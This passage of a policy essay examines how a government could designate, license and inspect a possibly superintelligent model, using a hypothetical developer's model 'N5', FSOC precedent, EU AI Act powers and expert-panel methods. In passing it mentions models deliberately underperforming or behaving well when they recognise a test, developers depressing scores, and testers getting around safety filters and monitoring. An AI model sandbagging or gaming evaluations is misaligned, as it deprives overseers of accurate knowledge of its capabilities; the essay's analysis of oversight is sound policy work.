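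MetLife sued to overturn the designation. The court could consider only whether the decision was "arbitrary and capricious", a standard that usually favours the agency. In *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council*, federal judge Rosemary Collyer (2016) nevertheless rescinded the designation for two reasons.

FSOC had departed from its own published guidance without admitting it. In the guidance, FSOC had promised to look at how vulnerable a company was to distress, but it assumed the distress and studied only the effects. It had also said that a threat had to be severe enough to do significant damage to the economy. Collyer wrote that "a summary of exposures and assets is not a prediction". FSOC had added up what other firms had at stake in MetLife without deducting $48.7 billion of collateral or estimating what anyone would actually lose.

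FSOC had also refused to consider what designation would cost MetLife, arguing that Congress had not asked for a cost-benefit analysis. Collyer held that FSOC had to consider the cost, relying partly on a clause requiring FSOC to weigh other risk-related factors it considered "appropriate". The Federal Reserve had not yet written the rules that MetLife would have to follow, so nobody could have calculated the cost with much precision.

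No appeals court reviewed this reasoning, because the government dropped its appeal, as Dinwoodie (2024) testified to Congress. FSOC itself released the other three companies it had designated, GE Capital, AIG and Prudential, between 2016 and 2018, and has designated none since.

FSOC's rules have changed with each administration. Guidance from 2019 required it to try regulating risky activities before designating any company, and to designate only if the benefits justified the costs. Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen said in 2023 that a designation under those rules could take six years, according to Fortune (2023). FSOC dropped both requirements that November. In March 2026 it proposed in the Federal Register (2026) to restore them and to require a threat of "severe" damage. FSOC would also tell a company under review how it could avoid designation. Comptroller of the Currency Jonathan Gould,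 a member who supported the proposal, had worked on MetLife's challenge as a private lawyer, according to American Banker's *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation*. In July FSOC was still working towards a final version, the US Treasury reported.

The Council of Inspectors General on Financial Oversight (2026) found that FSOC's designations committee had not met in the five years it reviewed, although the committee's charter calls for quarterly meetings. FSOC explained that nobody had selected a company for the committee to consider.

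An AI agency could easily repeat FSOC's first mistake. Suppose it announces that it will test every model with a fixed amount of computing power per question, then finds N5 much stronger with ten times as much and relies on that result. Even if the change is sensible, Northgate could make MetLife's argument unless the order acknowledges and explains it. Testing methods for AI change every few months, so the agency would have to explain such changes repeatedly. Congress can deal with the dispute over cost more simply, by specifying in the statute whether the agency must consider the company's losses.

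An AI agency would have an easier task than FSOC in one respect. FSOC had to predict how the failure of a healthy company might spread through the economy, while testers can run N5 and record what it does. That advantage is lost where a bill covers systems that "could lead to" superintelligence or that someone could "easily" modify, because the agency would then have to make a forecast too.

FSOC's designations were at least partly successful. GE Capital earned its release by selling most of its lending business, which made it much less dangerous to the financial system. AI developers might likewise remove a hazardous capability to escape designation. But GE Capital could become safer gradually while it kept operating, whereas a ban on superintelligence cannot allow a long period of negotiated improvement.

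### Voluntary review under the June 2026 order

Current US policy uses a form of designation with almost no legal consequences. Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directs officials to set up a classified process for testing how well AI models can attack and defend computers. The Director of the National Security Agency decides, after consulting other officials, which models are "covered frontier models".

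Developers can ask the government whether a model qualifies. If it does, they can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", which the government helps to choose. The order counts the days from this limited release, so the public might get the model much later, although PPC Land describes the process as a review before public release.

The whole process is voluntary, so if Northgate never approaches the government, the order gives nobody the power to stop N5 or even to insist on examining it. N5's results across fifty fields would also matter little, because the process measures only cyber capabilities. A model that was mediocre overall but excellent at breaking into computers would be more likely to be designated.

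The order also states that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. Tech Policy Press notes that some officials had earlier compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", which both the May draft and the final text rule out. PBS reported that President Trump had cancelled a signing event in May because he disliked the earlier version and did not want to endanger the American lead over China. The clause limits what officials can do under this order, but Congress could still pass a licensing law, and a later president could revoke the clause.

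Officials who have spent a year examining models under voluntary review will write better licensing rules than officials without that experience. CAISI had already agreed in May with several leading developers to test their models before release, according to EY. But the officials will have learned from companies that chose to cooperate, which may not be the companies a ban is meant to restrain.

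### Registering everyone and designating a few

Licensing suits a ban on superintelligence better than designation does, because failing to identify a superintelligent system may be impossible to correct. Under licensing, the developer has to come forward, officials see the evidence before the dangerous step, and the developer can't proceed while a slow agency decides. The burden depends on how many developers need a licence. If Congress required one for every model of moderate size, thousands of harmless projects would wait for approval, small companies would suffer more than large ones, and overworked officials might start approving applications with little scrutiny.

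Designation avoids the licensing queue and lets officials concentrate on the few companies that could plausibly build such a system. It is also easier to defend politically, because almost every developer can carry on as before. But its success depends on whether officials can identify the right model early and then win a legal challenge from a company with excellent lawyers, and FSOC has a poor record of winning such challenges.

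Congress could combine licensing in advance with designation. Every developer planning a training run above a fairly low compute threshold would register it, with a short description of the model and its intended uses. As with a drug's first trial, the developer would wait 30 days and could then go ahead unless the agency objected. Officials would look closely at only a few of the runs and designate those that might approach the statutory description. The developer of a designated run would need a licence for each further step, including internal use. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty is layered in a similar way.

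Registration would also make enforcement simpler. A prosecutor who charges Northgate with hiding a training run would have to prove how many operations the run used and that Northgate did not register it. These facts are far easier to explain to a jury than superintelligence. Some capable models will still fall below any compute threshold, so the agency would need a power like the European Commission's to designate a model that nobody reported.

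The effect of designation then depends on when the restrictions begin. If they begin only after a final vote, a company in MetLife's position could run N5 for 17 months while it argued against designation. To prevent this, Congress would have to start the restrictions when the developer receives notice that its model is under review, and limit how long they last without a decision. The FDA can similarly order a clinical hold on a drug trial by telephone, and the company must stop the trial while it contests the order.

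## Compulsory access to unreleased models and company records

An agency can license N5, designate it or put it on hold only if it knows what the model can do, and only Northgate knows that while N5 stays inside the company. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) recounts that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before launch. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it, and Anthropic did not then plan to put it on general sale. The wait before release has shortened for some models, but Delaney and colleagues expect companies to grow more reluctant to release models that speed up AI research, because competitors could use them too. A developer close to superintelligence would have the strongest reason to withhold its best model.

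The internal version may also be more powerful than the one customers eventually get. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, and internal systems that can start training runs.

Published test results are a poor substitute for access because the developer chooses them. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) says that developers sometimes report only results with the safeguards switched on, which makes a system look less dangerous than it would be if someone got around them. A ban on superintelligence would make the problem worse. Companies now like to advertise high scores, but under a ban they would want low ones, and Northgate could get them simply by giving N5 less computing power for each question.

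### What testers can learn from the model itself

The shallowest kind of access, which researchers call black-box, lets testers send questions to N5 and read its answers. That is enough to run the fifty-field test. If N5 beats the professionals in a field, and the questions weren't in its training data, the testers don't need to know how it produced its answers. A loss is harder to interpret, because N5 may lack the ability or the testers may have asked the questions badly. No set of questions can cover everything a person might type, so the results depend on the testers' skill. Black-box access is therefore better for showing that a system meets a legal description than for showing that it doesn't.

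Testers can remove some of that doubt by using a "helpful-only" version, which has no safeguards. Suppose the ordinary N5 refuses most of the tasks in virology and network security. Testers who had only that version would record two losses. Those losses would hardly affect a finding about "most cognitive work", but they could decide a case under the Sanders–Casar definition that covers the ability to destroy or disempower humanity. Testers can usually distinguish a refusal from a real inability if they have the helpful-only version and any reasoning the model writes out.

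Grey-box access lets testers see part of the model's workings, such as the probability that N5 assigns to each possible next word. Suppose N5 would give a dangerous correct answer once in a thousand tries. Testers who asked 100 times would have about a 90% chance of never seeing it, but the probabilities would reveal it. Grey-box access can also include fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on the testers' own examples. Any statute that covers systems that someone "can easily" modify practically requires fine-tuning access, because otherwise testers could only guess at the result of a modification.

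With white-box access, testers can read and alter all of the model's internal activity and retrain it however they like. Charnock and colleagues cite research in which such methods uncovered dangerous abilities that questioning the model had missed. They recommend this level of access when a decision about releasing a model depends on the test results, and a decision to halt one should require at least as much. This level also carries the greatest security risk, because someone with this access could reconstruct parts of the model or copy it.

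Testers need enough time to make use of deep access. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which developers may sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. In three weeks or less, testers can run existing tests and find obvious problems, but they usually can't design new tests or repeat failed ones. During a longer period, however, the developer may change the model so much that the testers end up describing an old version.

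### What only records and staff can show

Some of the facts needed for a determination do not appear in the model's answers. Officials need the training records to apply a compute threshold, and the training data to find out whether N5 had already seen the test questions. A model's capacity to "greatly accelerate" AI research, the first trait on the Sanders–Casar list, is easiest to judge from its effect on the developer's own researchers. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) says that Anthropic's staff reported an average fourfold gain in productivity with Mythos Preview. The paper calls for developers to disclose how long internal models work without human steering and what share of changes to the training system a human expert reviews. Self-reported productivity is weak evidence, but an agency with access to the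 underlying records could check it.

Officials also need records because models may behave differently during tests. A model might deliberately underperform, or behave well only because it recognises a test. Its behaviour in a log of six weeks of ordinary work is harder to fake, because for most of that time it had no particular reason to suspect a test. Officials can also use the training history to compare saved versions of a model. If the March version of N5 could write working attack software and the May version could not, they should ask what Northgate did to the model in between.

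Records can also show what a company knew and when. A Chinese legal commentary, Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), reports that safety experts found OpenAI's team had noticed unusual communications during testing in May, before the attack on Hugging Face, and had let training continue. Testers could not have learned that from the finished model's answers.

Staff can explain what the documents leave out, such as why the company abandoned a test halfway through. Some developers already allow limited access to records and staff. Anthropic gave METR existing internal documents for a review of one of its risk reports and answered questions in writing and in conversation. A METR employee also spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses. In another case, OpenAI only assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's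 own results. These arrangements were voluntary. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls access to training data, source code, logs and company documents "outside-the-box" and found it "highly limited" in practice.

### What S. 2938 would let officials demand

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill has the broadest list of materials of any US proposal considered here. According to the text in AGORA, section 4 would require developers to hand over, on request, whatever the Energy Secretary needs to run the testing programme. This may include a system's code, training data, weights and "interface engine" (possibly a slip for "inference engine", the software that runs a trained model), as well as detailed information about its training and design. The list does not mention interviews with staff.

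A developer that refused would owe at least $1 million a day. The fine applies to refusing materials as well as to unlawful deployment, so Kwon and Casper seem wrong to conclude that the bill has no enforcement mechanism for models used only inside a company. They base this on the bill's definition of deployment as giving access to someone outside the company. If Northgate had trained N5 with more than 10^26 operations and never released it, the secretary could still demand the weights and fine the company for withholding them. Northgate might reply that a purely internal model is not "for use in interstate or foreign commerce", as the bill requires, but courts usually read that phrase broadly.

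Kwon and Casper's stronger point is that the secretary can request materials only from a developer that officials already know about, and they would have no reason to ask about a model that is never released. The bill has no register of training runs and gives the department no express power to issue subpoenas or enter a building. Northgate could break the law for years without anybody noticing. The 30-day registration described earlier would fix much of this problem, because the department would know that a large run had taken place.

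### The EU's powers and the market they depend on

The EU's AI Act separates demands for information from demands for access. *Article 91* lets the European Commission require documents and any further information it needs to check whether a developer is complying. *Article 92* lets the AI Office, which oversees these models within the Commission, evaluate a model if that information is insufficient. The office may also do so to investigate systemic risks, for instance after an alert from the scientific panel. Each request must state its legal basis and set a deadline.

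For these evaluations, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the European Commission to ask for source code, weights, the computers that host a model, and at least as much access as the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also require a minimum speed, so Northgate could not comply by offering a connection too slow for proper tests. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion could owe $600 million. The minimum fine under S. 2938 would take about 20 months to reach that amount.

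The AI Office first used its power to request information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Huxiu reports that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and more than thirty other companies. The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic concerned incidents that summer in which their models broke into other organisations' systems. The office had found the documents the two companies volunteered to be insufficient, according to a Euronews report relayed by Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). This is some evidence that voluntary disclosure leaves out information officials want.

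Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, notes that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers those incidents at all. Because the Act applies to models placed on the EU market, an N5 that Northgate never sells seems to be outside it. Kwon and Casper give the opposing argument. The Act also covers AI systems a company puts into service for its own use, and one of its recitals treats a model as placed on the market once its developer builds it into such a system. Connecting N5 to Northgate's code and tools might therefore bring it under the Act. The argument is respectable, but a recital only helps to interpret a law, and a regulator facing a possible superintelligence should not have to win this dispute before it can examine the model. A legislature could settle the question in one sentence by covering any model above a threshold from the start of training.

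### Voluntary testing and state reporting laws

Voluntary agreements can give governments access to models that no law covers. Anthropic and OpenAI gave both CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute non-public versions of their safety filters, and government testers found ways around them that the companies then fixed. CAISI has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). But a company can withdraw its cooperation when the tests matter most. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that the British institute would not get the two companies' new models. The Trump administration had asked developers not to share them before release. It reversed the request in October, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's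 testing of AI models* (2026). British officials had no legal power to demand access in either month.

By September, the White House had also completed the framework for the voluntary cyber tests ordered in June but had not published it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much access the testers get.

State laws are compulsory and do cover internal models, though they mostly require paperwork. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require large developers to assess catastrophic risks from internal use and send regulators confidential summaries, normally every three months. Developers must also review their safety measures before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines that word. New York will also require developers to register. Officials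 would learn from the registration that Northgate exists, but not that it has built N5.

Neither state gives its regulator a way to check the summaries against the model or the original test results. Northgate could report that it considers N5's risks low without mentioning the forty-one fields. Illinois goes further and requires annual audits by outside firms, which begin in 2028 according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. An auditor who sees internal records might learn about N5 even if customers never do. California's whistleblower protection could work sooner, since a worried employee can tell officials which model to ask about.

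### Trade secrets

Northgate would object that its weights and training methods are among the most valuable secrets in the world. US law protects such secrets but does not exempt them from inspection. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property, so the government may have to pay for taking them. Monsanto had submitted safety data on its pesticides to the Environmental Protection Agency, which could publish some of the data and use it to assess competitors' products.

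Whether Monsanto could be owed compensation depended on the law in force when it submitted the data. Between 1972 and 1978 the law guaranteed that trade secrets would stay confidential, so breaking that guarantee could require compensation. After 1978 the law specified in advance how the agency would use companies' data, so a company that still applied to sell a pesticide could not claim that it had expected otherwise. The Court also refused to stop the programme, because Monsanto could sue for money afterwards if the government had taken its property.

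The lesson for a drafter is to state the rules before anyone submits anything, and to promise no more secrecy than the agency will keep. But the reasoning doesn't fully fit an unreleased model. Monsanto received permission to sell a pesticide in return for its data, while a company that uses N5 only for its own research has not asked the government for anything. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Court declined to treat ordinary commerce, in that case selling raisins, as a special benefit that the government may grant in exchange for property. It distinguished pesticides because they are dangerous, and that reason should also apply to a possible superintelligence.

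Publishing a company's secrets is legally riskier than inspecting them in private. Massachusetts lost a federal appeal in 2002 over a law that made tobacco companies submit their ingredient lists and allowed the state to publish them. If officials examine N5 in private and tell no competitor how it works, Northgate keeps its secret. The objection therefore justifies strict confidentiality but is only a weak reason to deny access.

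### Warrants and subpoenas

The Fourth Amendment limits searches of businesses as well as homes. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), an Idaho electrical and plumbing contractor turned away a workplace-safety inspector who had no warrant, and the Supreme Court ruled that the inspector needed one. Such a warrant is fairly easy to get, because an inspector without evidence of a violation can instead show that a neutral inspection plan selected the business. A judge can also issue the warrant without telling the company first, so inspectors could still make a surprise visit to Northgate's data centre.

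Inspectors don't need a warrant in a few "closely regulated" industries, but in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) the Supreme Court listed only four: liquor, guns, mining and junkyards. AI developers probably wouldn't qualify without a much longer history of regulation. A statute that relied on warrantless entry could fail in court just when the agency needed it. Congress would lose little by requiring warrants except in emergencies.

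Officials can obtain most documents by subpoena, without entering the building. *Patel* requires that a business be able to take its objections to a neutral decision-maker before it faces a penalty for refusing. S. 2938 does not provide for that, so a company could challenge the bill's daily fine. An older case, *Endicott Johnson v. Perkins* (1943), helps the agency. A shoe manufacturer withheld payroll records, arguing that the law didn't cover the factories in question, and the Court held that the Labor Secretary could get the records first and decide on coverage afterwards. With a similar subpoena power, an AI agency could demand N5's training logs to find out whether N5 was above the threshold.

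Interviews raise a separate problem when violating the same law can lead to prison, because employees, unlike the company, have a privilege against self-incrimination. Under a ban with sentences of up to 20 years, Northgate's engineers might refuse to answer the most important questions. Congress could let the agency compel their testimony and bar prosecutors from using it against them. That would make some convictions harder to win, which seems acceptable if it helps the agency determine whether N5 is superintelligent.

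### Theft from the examiner and too few examiners

An agency that collected the weights of every frontier model would be an unusually attractive target for spies. The Energy Department, which S. 2938 would put in charge, discovered in 2020 that hackers had reached its business networks through compromised SolarWinds software. The department said the hackers had not reached its national security functions, but that would do little to reassure Northgate.

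Officials can examine a model's weights without taking them away from the company. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues suggest testing on the developer's premises, or through an interface that lets testers study the model's internal activity while the weights stay on the company's servers. Anthropic (2026), which has an interest in the matter, proposes that outside evaluators with sensitive access meet security requirements proportional to the damage a leak could do. Companies can reasonably ask the government to meet the same requirements.

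But testing at Northgate lets the company watch, and if it can see every question, it can train N5 to do badly on the next round. The EU rules address this by letting the Commission order a developer to stop logging the tests. That keeps the questions secret but removes a record that could show whether an examiner had copied something. Both sides would probably be better off if a third party kept a sealed log that officials could open only if they suspected a leak.

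Finding enough qualified examiners may be the hardest problem. If ten developers each produced four major internal models a year, and each evaluation took 20 business days, three or four teams working all year could cover them. But the developers would also want to hire the people on those teams, at salaries few governments can match. Kwon and Casper also point out that internal models can change continually through further training and new tools, so an evaluation in January may be out of date by March. They contrast this with nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site. Permanent inspectors at the few largest AI developers would notice many of these changes, and could send for specialists when a new version looked different enough to test again.

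## How experts turn test results into a finding

Suppose examiners test N5 for several weeks and give the results to a panel of nine specialists. N5 beat its human competitors in forty-one of fifty fields, and its scores fell when it had less computing power for each question. The panel has to say whether N5 outperforms human experts at most cognitive work, and how confident the panel is in that answer. The forty-one wins don't settle the question on their own, because the number depends on which tasks the testers chose, how many tries they gave N5 and which humans it competed against.

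### Time horizons

The best-known measure comparing AI models with people is METR's "50% time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defined the measure and timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models reach up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks.

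At that pace, a finding is soon out of date. FSOC took 17 months to designate MetLife, and the horizon would grow about 26-fold in that time. A panel working at FSOC's speed would finish its report on N5 after Northgate had started using a far stronger system.

The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the estimate for any one model. Cotra (2026) reports METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because few of the tasks were long enough to challenge the model. ErnestScribbler (2026), a pseudonymous analyst, redid the calculation in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* with more realistic uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but counting people's failed attempts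 raised the horizons by 28–47%.

METR's own choices also affect its estimates. In January, METR (2026) changed its pool of tasks, and the measured doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. In March, METR (2026) described a correction to its statistical model that had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. So a panel should not let a halt depend on whether N5's horizon is 20 hours or 30.

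Better tests would need longer tasks, and people have to do those tasks first. Timing two specialists on each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours, or eighty weeks of full-time work. Equal proportional increases in task length also do not mean equal gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks.

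A bigger problem for a statute about "most cognitive work" is that time horizons cover mainly work with checkable answers. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI, a research group, likewise found recent acceleration mostly in programming and mathematics. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's results with OpenAI's and Google's figures for their own internal work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

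The same bias could produce N5's forty-one wins. If the testers picked fields where a computer can mark the answers, N5 might win most of the fifty and still lose at most of the work professionals do. The panel can guard against this by drawing the fields from a standard list of occupations before anyone runs N5.

### Best performance and reliable performance

A model that can do something once may not do it every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. The questions came in groups of four close variants, and the strictest score required a correct answer on four tries at each variant, sixteen in all. On that score the same five models averaged about 86%.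 The strict score also widened gaps between models. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed the leader, GPT-6.2 Astra, by 6.6 percentage points on a single try and by 29.4 points on the strict score.

The right score depends on what the statute covers. If it concerns whether N5 could design a pathogen, one success in sixteen attempts is alarming, because an attacker can keep trying and may need only one success. Reliability matters more if the statute concerns whether N5 outperforms professionals at their jobs, because employers need work that is consistently right. Drafters rarely specify which score to use, so the panel should report both.

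The panel should also hold people to the same standard. In *Humanity's First Exam*, people working without tools answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, even after the researchers had dropped every question that fewer than three out of four people solved. They weren't asked for sixteen correct answers in a row, and if their mistakes fell at random, they would manage that only about 21% of the time. People would probably do better, because someone who can count mugs tends to keep counting them correctly. But a panel that expected perfection from N5 alone could fail to recognize a superintelligence because it made mistakes counting mugs. The test is also harder on models than everyday use would be, because the researchers chose questions that at least one model had already answered wrongly.

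Computing power changes these results, as it did for N5. When Gemini 4 Carbon had more computing power for reasoning, its strict score on mathematical and algorithmic questions rose from 55% to 97.5%, while its score on visual ones rose by only three points. A statement that a model "can" or "cannot" do something therefore means little unless the panel also states how much computing power the model had.

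### Perplexity as a shared yardstick

Pachocki proposed basing industry-wide limits on perplexity, a measure of text prediction that avoids the problem of choosing tasks. His colleagues Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, followed in late November with a broader proposal. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they want AI companies to agree on successive limits to superintelligence and to have safeguards in place before each step up.

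The figures are hard to compare across companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objects that Anthropic's software splits text into more tokens, the small pieces a model predicts one at a time. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, but one company splits it into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,800. The second company's average log-perplexity per token would be about 28% lower, so its model would wrongly look closer to a limit. Measuring both models per character on the same unseen text would solve this.

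Kaplan, who published Anthropic's own figures in reply, also warns that companies could easily game a limit on perplexity, and that it would push them towards more reinforcement learning, the later training that perplexity doesn't account for. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* gives some evidence of how much that training adds. It estimates that capability rose 52% as fast among open models with the same perplexity as among the best open models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same held for the leading companies' closed models, a cap on perplexity would at most halve the pace of progress, though Ivanov doubts he can assume that it holds for them.

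A more basic defect for a panel is that perplexity doesn't compare a model with people. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) expects "further transformative capabilities" when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.7, but adds, "I don't know what those capabilities will be". A panel could sensibly use perplexity to choose which models to test, but not to decide whether N5 is better than a tax lawyer.

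### What a positive test is worth

Suppose the panel has a test that catches 90% of the systems that meet the legal description and wrongly flags 10% of those that don't. If the test flags N5, the probability that N5 is superintelligent depends on how common such systems are among the models that reach the panel. Many people would overlook this and conclude that the probability is 90%.

Suppose 5% of the models tested are superintelligent. Out of 1,000 models, 50 are superintelligent, and the test flags 45 of them. It also flags 95 of the other 950. Only 45 of the 140 flagged models are superintelligent, so a flagged model has about a 32% chance of being superintelligent. A negative result is much more conclusive, because only 5 of the 860 unflagged models, or about 0.6%, are superintelligent.

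If a second test with the same error rates also flagged N5, the probability would rise from 32% to 81%, provided the two tests' errors were independent. Two tests that share questions, or are based on the same wrong assumption about how to get the best performance out of a model, could both be wrong for the same reason, in which case the second adds very little evidence.

Nobody has the numbers these calculations need. Testers can't measure how often a test catches superintelligence without confirmed cases to try it on. They can get a partial estimate by training an ordinary model to hide a known skill and seeing how often the test uncovers it. The 5% starting figure is even more of a guess. The panel should still do the calculation, using several starting figures, because members who skip it are likely to assume the flag settles the question.

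### How nine opinions become one

The simplest way to combine the panel's views is to vote. The French mathematician Condorcet showed in 1785 that a majority of fairly good judges can be right much more often than any one of them. If nine members judge independently and each is right 70% of the time, the majority is right about 90% of the time. But if each member is right less than half the time, the majority does worse than a single member. At 40% each, it is right only about 27% of the time.

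Requiring more votes for a finding reduces the chance of wrongly declaring a system superintelligent but raises the chance of missing one that is. The table assumes the same nine independent members, each right 70% of the time whether or not N5 qualifies.

| Votes needed to find that N5 qualifies | Chance of recognising a system that qualifies | Chance of wrongly finding that another system does |
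|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 90% | 10% |
| 6 of 9 | 73% | 2.5% |
| 7 of 9 | 46% | 0.4% |
| 9 of 9 | 4% | 0.002% |

If seven votes were required, this panel would miss more than half of the systems the statute is meant to stop, and a unanimity rule would make the ban almost useless.

Real experts aren't independent. The nine may have trained in the same few laboratories, hold shares in the same companies and read the same test report. Suppose in half the cases they rely on one shared assumption and so all give the same answer, which is right 70% of the time. In the other half they judge independently. Their majority is then right about 80% of the time, so half the gain from having nine members is lost.

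Averaging numerical estimates has the same limit. If any two experts' errors have a correlation of *r*, then averaging *n* experts' estimates is only as accurate as averaging those of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent experts. With a correlation of 0.5, nine experts are equivalent to 1.8 independent ones, and the 60 on the EU's scientific panel would be equivalent to just under two. A legislature that wants better findings should therefore worry less about the panel's size than about whether its members think differently and work from different tests.

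*Humanity's First Exam* reports a case of shared error among AI models. Fifteen of the 18 models, which came from three companies, failed the same version of one spatial puzzle, and 78 of the 108 answers to that version were wrong. A panel that had several AI models check its work could make a similar mistake while believing it had several independent opinions.

Many scientific bodies prefer to talk until everyone can sign one text. Discussion has an advantage over voting, since a member who knows that some of the questions were in N5's training data can tell the others. But junior members may defer to a famous colleague, and a unanimous text is often vague. All nine members would probably sign a statement that N5 "shows advanced capabilities in many domains", but the official who has to decide would learn nothing from it.

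### Delphi and Cooke's method

Structured elicitation is meant to let experts learn from each other with less social pressure. In the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, each expert gives an estimate and reasons in private. A coordinator circulates a summary without names, and everyone estimates again, usually for two or more further rounds. In an early experiment, seven specialists estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to cripple American arms production. Their estimates ranged from 50 to 5,000 at first and from 167 to 360 by the end. No one knows whether the final estimates were more accurate, and experts can converge just because they dislike standing out. The panel should keep the first-round estimates and reasons on file so that readers can see how far the experts moved and why.

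Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked at Delft in the Netherlands, designed a method that tests the experts. Each expert first answers a set of questions whose answers the organisers know or soon will, giving a middle estimate and a range that should contain the truth 90% of the time. Experts whose ranges are narrow and contain the truth about that often get more weight on the real question, and those who do badly may get none. Abigail Colson and Cooke reviewed 33 such studies in 2017, scoring experts on questions that had not been used to set their weights. Weighting by performance beat equal weighting in 26 of the studies on a combined measure of accuracy and precision.

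A panel on N5 could ask its members to predict how Northgate's previous model would do on ten unpublished tests, then run the tests. The panel would give less weight to a member whose 90% ranges contained the result on only four of the ten tests, however distinguished she was. The method works less well if N5 differs greatly from its predecessors, because skill at judging earlier models may not carry over. It would still be better than weighting members by reputation.

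### How well experts have judged AI progress

The record so far gives little reason to trust unaided expert opinion. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. The combined answer gave a 50% chance by 2047, thirteen years sooner than a similar survey had found a year before. When they asked other respondents about every occupation instead of every task, the date was 2116. The two questions describe almost the same machines, so the wording alone moved the answer by 69 years. Drafters who switch between "tasks", "domains" and "work" should expect their experts' answers to shift just as easily.

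In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament, AI specialists gave an 8.6% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Forecasters with excellent records on other subjects gave a 2.3% chance. An AI reached that standard in July 2025, so knowing the field had helped the specialists only a little.

People who study AI progress full-time have also had to revise their forecasts quickly. In January 2026 Cotra guessed that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, and by March she thought that far too cautious. METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to her first guess, but METR used a different and harder set of tasks, so the figure can't show whether that guess was right. Changes like this every few months make forecasts difficult to score.

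METR's estimate in November that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in pace was a larger surprise. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that this implies a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their model had given under a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They now give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

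Experts also draw different conclusions from the same evidence. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and METR acknowledged that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) treats the assessment as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence. Naam thinks the companies' internal figures contradict forecasts of imminent superintelligence.

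Such disagreements affect a determination through the starting probability. A member who shares Naam's view might start at 1%, and the test described above would raise her estimate to only 8%. A colleague who agrees with Lifland and his co-authors might start at 20% and end at 69%. Both would have seen the same result and calculated correctly. The panel can't remove this disagreement by testing N5 again with the same questions, but it can show the official that the disagreement comes from the starting probabilities.

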